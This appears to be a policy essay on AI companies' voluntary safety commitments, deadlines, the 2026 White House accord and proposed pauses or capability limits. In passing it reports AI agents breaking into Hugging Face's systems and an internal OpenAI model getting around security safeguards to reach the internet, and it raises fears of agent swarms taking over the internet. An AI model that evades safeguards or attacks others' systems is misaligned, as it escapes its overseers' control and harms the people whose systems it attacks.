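A pause that binds only the leaders could let outsiders catch up, as the Chinese vitamin makers did. But the leaders would save what they now spend on racing each other, and they could keep their prices up until a better model arrived. They would gain most if newcomers had to obey the same rules. An audit that costs $20 million a year takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company with sales of $50 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100 million.

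The objection is therefore strongest against the arrangement Ferguson described, in which the leaders agree the terms in private and a regulator then imposes them on everyone. It is weaker against a rule that applies only to models above a high capability threshold, with an independent body setting the tests and the expiry date. Even then, somebody has to keep the threshold from gradually falling to the level of small companies' models.

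## AI companies' dated safety promises

Competition law leaves rival AI companies fairly free to promise safety work by a shared date. They have done so twice, in Seoul in May 2024 and at a White House meeting in December 2026. The promises they made to the Biden administration in 2023 had almost no dates, and the record of those promises gives some idea of what companies do without deadlines.

### The White House commitments of 2023

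In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to look for dangers before release by having people attack their models, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. They agreed to start immediately and continue until laws covered the same issues, but hardly any of the promises had a deadline.

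In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on 363, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

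The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13. Companies did worst on guarding model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but its scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) They did best on watermarking sound and images, with 92 per cent, partly because companies with no models that generate sound or images passed automatically.

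A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Some high scores are also generous, since every company earned a point for reporting its models' capabilities, which it would have done anyway to sell them. The study therefore measures what companies disclosed better than what they did, and it cannot show how much the promises changed their behavior.

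The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so the first group's extra two months probably explain little of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. In that case, the companies that signed early were those that had to change least to keep the promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 for the other ten companies. Some cartels likewise lasted longer with a trade association's help, but the forum's members are also among the largest developers and have the most staff to write safety documents, which may explain their higher scores.

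Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done to keep it. A reporting date like this would have given the 2023 commitments a deadline that anyone could check.

### The Seoul deadline

On 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies would each publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France. According to AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not stay below the thresholds. The summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025 (*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*, 2025), so the companies had almost nine months.

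Three of the original 16 companies had little left to do, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023 and Google DeepMind published one in the month of the Seoul summit. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four frameworks in September, five months before the deadline. The fourth came from Magic, a smaller company that was not among the original 16.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, keeps a list of the frameworks. An early version, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, is undated but must come from between February and August 2025, since it includes a draft that xAI published in February and replaced in August. Four more companies had joined the commitments by the time of this version. The table compares it with METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

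| Companies | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Framework | Framework |
| xAI | Draft | Framework |
| Nvidia | None | Framework |
| IBM, Samsung | A related document | No framework |
| 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | None | None |

Nine of the original 16 seem to have met the date, or ten if a draft counts. The early list does not give publication dates, so one or two may have been slightly late. Several frameworks appeared in the days around the summit, which suggests the deadline at least affected when companies published.

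The February 2025 deadline seems to have lost most of its influence once it passed. Over the rest of the year, Nvidia published a framework and xAI finished its own, but the other eight companies without one still had none in December. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that these included all three Chinese signatories. When browser makers missed their date for dropping old encryption, most of them announced a new one at once, but the Seoul commitments had no second date and no penalty. A company that had already been embarrassed by missing the February deadline therefore had little to gain by publishing in June.

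### How much the frameworks promised

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the same companies more harshly nine days after the summit opened. It found that ten of the original 16 had not fully met the commitment, including Meta and xAI, which had both published a document. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project graded what the documents promised, whereas METR's list shows only who published one.

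The later frameworks have similar weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found many elements missing or loosely specified, and commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them. The paper acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

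This kind of slippage is easy when the date is fixed but the document is loosely defined. Suppose a company needs six more weeks to agree on a threshold at which it would stop training. It can miss the summit deadline and appear on a list of defaulters, or it can publish on time and write that it will "consider appropriate measures", which does it less harm. The Seoul text also lets companies change their approach later if they explain the change publicly, so a company can meet the deadline with a strict framework and then relax it.

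### Two disputes over lateness

xAI set itself a second deadline, 10 May 2025, for the final version of its framework. It missed that too, according to the Midas Project's findings, as reported by Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. In July it released a new model, Grok 4, without any safety report, as described by Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Its fuller *xAI Risk Management Framework* (2025) carries the date 20 August, six months after the Paris summit. Outsiders cannot tell whether xAI did not want limits on Grok 4 or had too few people to write the document.

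People disagree about whether Google published a safety report late. In 2023 Google promised to publish safety reports on its most powerful new models. In early 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on hard problems. Google said its tests of the earlier model still applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed the new version was safe to launch. A week after the update, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a model card (the safety report that accompanies a new model). Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* concludes that Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro for seven days before the model card appeared.

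If that is right, Google was a week late, but it was on time if the update was only a new way of running the old model. Only Google, which owed the report, knew which was true. A deadline tied to a release works only if everyone agrees on what counts as a release. Companies could avoid the argument by promising a report on the day customers first use a newly trained set of weights, whatever name it is released under. An auditor could then check that date in the company's records.

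### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (xAI's business now belongs to SpaceX, the name that the White House used in December.) The full text appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of protection:

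- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems

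The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord has no common auditor or single method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor that suits it. The accord also has no penalties. When a reporter asked Trump whether it was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding, yeah."

Mowshowitz expects the companies to comply because the steps are basic. He argues that no company could publicly say it had no internal controls or no team to check them. He doubts that a board committee will achieve much unless its members pay attention. OpenAI already had such a committee when its agents broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026. He concludes that the committee either did not hear what it needed to or failed to act.

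His argument fits Barrett's theory of treaties, in which everybody signs an agreement only when it requires little. Meta, xAI and Nvidia had actively opposed a standards group that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, yet all six signed the accord. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amazon did not sign either, and Mowshowitz was unsure whether the two companies had refused or had not been asked.

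### The dates set on 3 December

The accord had no dates until the six companies met the administration's task force on 3 December. The White House statement, as CNA reported it, is firmer about some steps than others.

| Date | Step | Wording | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | Firm: the companies "agreed" | Little, since a company can rename an existing team |
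| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Firm: "agreed" | The auditor's name, if the company gives it |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Firm: "agreed" | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls | Firm: "committed" | Little, unless companies publish them |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | Soft: "will aim to" | Whether the company reports a meeting |

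Some firmly worded promises require little. By the end of December the companies must have announced a process for introducing controls, but the controls can come later. They must also have hired an auditor, but the first audit has no set date. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for work that begins in the summer. 凤凰网 also overstated the soft promise, reporting that the companies had promised to set up the committees by 31 January, whereas the White House said only that they would aim to have the committees meet.

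No deadline had passed by 4 December 2026, so no company had yet kept or missed one. Their earlier records offer a rough guide:

| Signatory | Score on the 2023 commitments | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Published before the promise |
| Anthropic | 80% | Published before the promise |
| Google | 77% | Published in the month of the promise |
| Meta | 67% | Published around the deadline |
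| Nvidia | 50% | Joined later; published during 2025 |
| SpaceX (then xAI) | Did not sign | Draft at the deadline, full version six months later |

The first three companies have usually done the work before promising it, so they seem the most likely to finish on time. SpaceX and Nvidia are harder to predict. But hiring an auditor takes less time than deciding when to stop training a model, and the companies accepted the first date only four weeks ahead, so some had probably already chosen an auditor.

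A report from the government's AI task force might also give the companies a reason to meet their deadlines. Trump announced the task force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the count began on 4 October, the report is due on 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' second deadline. The task force could announce now that its report will list which companies met each date. As with the late reviews in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, any effect would depend on the companies knowing this in advance.

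### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who come from outside but work inside the company. This is closer oversight than an external audit, in which the auditor may see only what the company chooses to show. Amodei's commitment did not depend on what rivals did. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which endorsed the proposal but did not commit his own company to anything.

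Signing the accord does not commit Google, Meta, Nvidia or SpaceX to embedded evaluators, since an auditor who visits twice a year would satisfy it. This matters most for promises to wait, which depend on quick detection. If a company began a training run in March, an embedded evaluator could report it that month, while an auditor who arrived in June could only find it in the records. How much an evaluator can detect and report depends on which systems the company opens to them and whom they may tell.

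### When a law sets the date

xAI was six months late for Seoul but slightly early for a law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. Two days before, xAI updated its policy, now called the *xAI Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), and declared that it complied with the act. The comparison flatters the law a little, because xAI had done much of the writing by August. It is also xAI's own claim that the framework complies.

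A legal deadline can make an earlier voluntary one easier to keep. Suppose an audit programme costs $20 million a year. If no law is expected, a company that ignores the voluntary date saves $20 million every year. If a law will require the same programme six months after that date, the company saves only $10 million, once, and even mild criticism might outweigh that. But its managers could also treat only the legal date as binding and put off the work until then.

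The effect depends on whether the law requires the same work as the accord. California's act requires a company to describe how it uses outside evaluators but not to hire any, so a company could obey the act and still miss the accord's first deadline. New York's RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after that deadline. It gives companies a reason to have their internal controls ready by then, but less reason to sign a contract with an auditor.

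Legal requirements can also take effect in stages. The European Union's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company planning around penalties would therefore have had at least two possible deadlines.

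Governments can miss their own deadlines when nobody can punish them. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to take several steps against state AI laws by 11 March 2026. More than a month after that date, three of the steps, including a review to identify "onerous" state laws, were incomplete or had not been made public, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026).

That campaign could also weaken the legal dates that support the voluntary ones. In the autumn, Mowshowitz saw signs of another attempt in Congress to suspend state AI laws before newly elected members take their seats in January. A company that expects such an attempt to succeed has less reason to prepare for New York's law, and so less reason to finish early.

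## AI companies' pauses and slowdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their work during 2026, although the deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027 do not require anyone to slow down. The heads of several companies also agreed publicly that AI progress should slow, but not by how much. Their companies' written policies already allowed them to stop waiting if rivals kept going.

### Exits written in advance

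OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the safeguards that OpenAI requires before it releases a model with dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the company added that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

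This clause applies only after a rival's release, so a rumour that a rival is training something dangerous is not enough. OpenAI would also announce any change publicly, so it could not abandon its commitments in secret. But OpenAI alone decides whether it has met the conditions. Google gave itself a broader exit in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

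Under its old Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February and has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors", replaced this with a less strict rule. Anthropic now has to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" only while it has a significant lead, and only until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has the appendix.

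An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The employee argues that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post also acknowledges that Anthropic had let people believe it was "binding ourselves to the mast". On this account, Anthropic gave up less than it seemed to because its original promise was weaker than people thought.

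Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and decides that its next model is too dangerous to train. Under this rule, it must wait only until a rival draws level, which takes about three months at most. If the two companies start level, neither has to wait, even if both are worried. The pause is therefore shortest when the gap is small, which is also when the leader takes the most risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. The rule is practical because a leader can follow it without falling behind. However, a leader that wants to carry on can persuade itself that its lead is small.

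### Separate stops

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result.

The US government also imposed delays in June and July, when the Trump administration restricted the release of several frontier models, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. The restrictions covered releases, not training, but they held back two rivals in the same summer. The companies have never agreed among themselves to do that.

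In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed an open letter about the pace of development, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. Fortune calls the wording careful and slightly vague. The employees asked for the means to slow development but not for a slowdown now, so a person who opposed a pause could still sign. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show how many employees would want their own company to slow down if its rivals did. A survey that asked this would show whether staff see the race as an assurance game.

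OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. In August it described a two-week pause and new security controls after the Hugging Face break-in, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The pause covered training to prepare its latest models for deployment, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

In September, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

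OpenAI paused each time because of a problem with its own systems. Rivals had less reason to pause, even if their models had similar faults. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same month that OpenAI paused, but neither company had agreed to wait for the other.

### Agreement without a speed

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet.

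Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. He believed that spending even an extra year or two on making models behave as intended could greatly reduce the risk.

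Under his proposal, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman replied within days that pacing means accepting slower progress than might otherwise be possible, but not stopping, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large training run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also welcomed "deliberate pacing".

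A company's promise to move more slowly than it could is almost impossible to check. If a company releases a model in October and says it could have released it in August, its rivals have to take its word for it. None of the leaders named a maximum rate of progress, a way to measure it or a start date for the slowdown.

Releases did not visibly slow. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's plan. The companies had probably done much of the work on these models before September, so the releases are poor evidence of what they did afterwards.

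METR examined Anthropic from the inside between 12 August and 29 October. It estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate also covers work done before the essay, but it shows how much Anthropic would have to slow down just to return to its 2025 pace.

### A proposed limit on capability

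On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits on progress and not cross them until people were better able to understand and monitor what AI does. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better predictions.

Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) gives the figures that OpenAI published, on a logarithmic scale:

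| Level | Log perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 |
| Powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appear | below 0.8 |
| Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68 to 0.7 |

If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to a choice between 2.7 equally likely options. A loss of 0.69 would be equivalent to a choice between 2.0 options.

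Under a perplexity limit, an event would determine how long companies had to wait. Nobody could train a model beyond, say, 0.75 until researchers had reached an agreed milestone, such as a better way of monitoring models' reasoning. Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki left the first limit and its starting date open.

Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses. Companies use different training and test data, so they would first have to agree on how to compare their scores. Letting a model reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a company could stay within the limit and still build something more dangerous. Publishing the figures also shows competitors how far ahead or behind OpenAI is. Outsiders cannot verify the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code, according to Diario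 TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

### 30 November

Eight days later Amodei published his second essay. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. He said that the delay would last at least six weeks and that no incident had prompted it. The company wanted to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had also put off full internal use of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

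Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure from investors. It could also be that Anthropic is willing to wait longer only if its rivals have to wait too.

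OpenAI published its own statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, later that day. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI should "maximize human empowerment". They give this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They acknowledge that competition drives progress and prevents a concentration of power, and that countries see the most capable systems as vital to their security.

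The statement proposes limits that can loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI adds that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that a company slowing down alone cannot know whether the others are doing the same. This is the problem a player faces in an assurance game. But Constantin points out that OpenAI did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

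The two companies differ mainly on who should set the limits. OpenAI wants developers to agree on them among themselves, while Amodei wants a law and a government agency that can block the training or release of a model. He welcomed OpenAI's perplexity figures, however, as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI.

### Why this was not a joint timetable

Each announcement lacked a step, a date or a second party.

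| Announcement | Step | When the wait ends | Who else promised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September calls for pacing | None specified | Not stated | Several leaders agreed in general terms |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stop training and testing its most capable models | When OpenAI is satisfied with its safeguards | Nobody |
| Anthropic's training delay | Do not start pretraining | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied | Nobody |
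| Anthropic's waiting period | Keep new models out of capabilities research | 14 days after training | Nobody |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Do not pass a capability threshold | When developers meet an agreed safety standard | Nobody yet |

Google therefore did not defect by releasing models that autumn, and Anthropic's rivals gave up nothing in return for its delay.

Anthropic's rivals would find it hard to rely on the delay because nobody outside the company saw the original November date. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and moved on to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another thought a fake pause unlikely unless superintelligence was only a few months away, because until then Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. The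 same exception appears in the theory of repeated games, where the prospect of losing trust does not deter a breach that wins the race for good.

The 14-day wait may be even harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, and has not said that anyone will log which projects use a new model. If Anthropic kept such a log, an evaluator working inside the company could examine it and report violations.

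### How much time the delays buy

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of each wait in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). His figures are medians from a model of how AI speeds up its own development:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
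|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week training delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates this. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. When the training run starts, it can use methods that did not exist in November, so the company recovers much of the lost time. Stopping the research for six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities far more.

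Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay against a competitor's position, Lifland against the arrival of dangerous AI. Both could be right, since a company can give up half of a three-month lead and hardly change when dangerous AI arrives, because a rival will build it at about the same time.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. This is only weak evidence that investors were not worried about the cost, because index funds had to buy the stock that day and the company's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay.

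Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He assumes that six more generations of models separate Anthropic from an AI it can no longer control and that nothing advances during each 14-day wait, so the waits would add up to 84 days. The same calculation gives 12 to 18 months for the wait that Amodei wants required by law. This is much more than Lifland's estimate, because Lifland assumes that other work continues. Häggström considers his assumptions generous and thinks six generations may be far too many.

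### Whether to stop alone

Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against SURA, and Zvi Mowshowitz and Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin have replied to Alexander.

Amodei believes that a careful company does more good by continuing to compete. A leader can develop safety methods that others adopt, and its example influences recruits, customers and the press. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he admits that a company in the lead has more influence over others but also accelerates the field. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He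 says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that they couldn't.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrated this reasoning with rough numbers. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance when a less careful company does, then Anthropic makes a good outcome less likely by dropping out while its rivals carry on.

The result changes if stopping might persuade the others to stop. Suppose a general halt would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95 per cent, and let *q* be the chance that Anthropic's exit brings one about. Stopping is better when

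0.95*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) ≥ 0.80, that is, when *q* ≥ 57 per cent.

If Anthropic's leadership gave only a 70 per cent chance of success, the threshold would fall to 29 per cent. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much safer Anthropic is than its rivals, and on whether anyone would follow its example. Anthropic's own staff are badly placed to judge its relative safety impartially. Nobody has good evidence on whether others would follow, although the dean who made Presbyterian Hospital wait in 1927 found that other hospitals did not.

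Mowshowitz agrees with much of what Amodei wants from Congress but thinks his case against a pause is incomplete. He argues that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone, but not to one that included China. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that bound every relevant party. Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how it would notice if it could not. A company's promise to stop if it concludes that it cannot build AI safely restrains it only if it is looking for evidence that could support that conclusion.

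Amodei's support for a binding law would be better evidence of his intentions than a short voluntary wait, but the record on that is also mixed. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, the government could have asked a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The November essay calls for much wider powers but, as Tech Trenches points out, names no bill or sponsor for the speed limit.

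### What governments have agreed

An agreement among American companies could slow development by at most the length of their lead over China, which Amodei puts at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, and so would probably require an international agreement.

In September, the United States and China announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help each side avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, but neither government has promised to slow down. Amodei welcomed the channel while insisting that the United States keep its export controls on chips.

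President Trump has refused to slow American AI development. In September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). Democrats won control of Congress in November and may try to pass safety rules, but Trump could veto them. A Chinese official deciding whether an American offer of a joint pause was serious would have to weigh the president's words against the companies'.

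Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. The pause would be a credible signal because a government that meant to race would be reluctant to give up the time. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei fears that China would instead use the pause to catch up.

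A more gradual approach would begin with American rules, so that inspectors and companies could learn at home how to check a limit before two rival governments had to rely on it. The AI Futures Project accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that this may be a good place to start, although its own slowdown scenario puts international coordination first.

Proposals for a verified international pause usually start with the chips needed to train large models. Governments would locate existing chips, monitor them, and introduce restrictions in stages as they became able to verify compliance. A government could secretly train an AI model without producing a signal comparable to a nuclear explosion, so its rivals would need much of the monitoring in place before they could safely pause.
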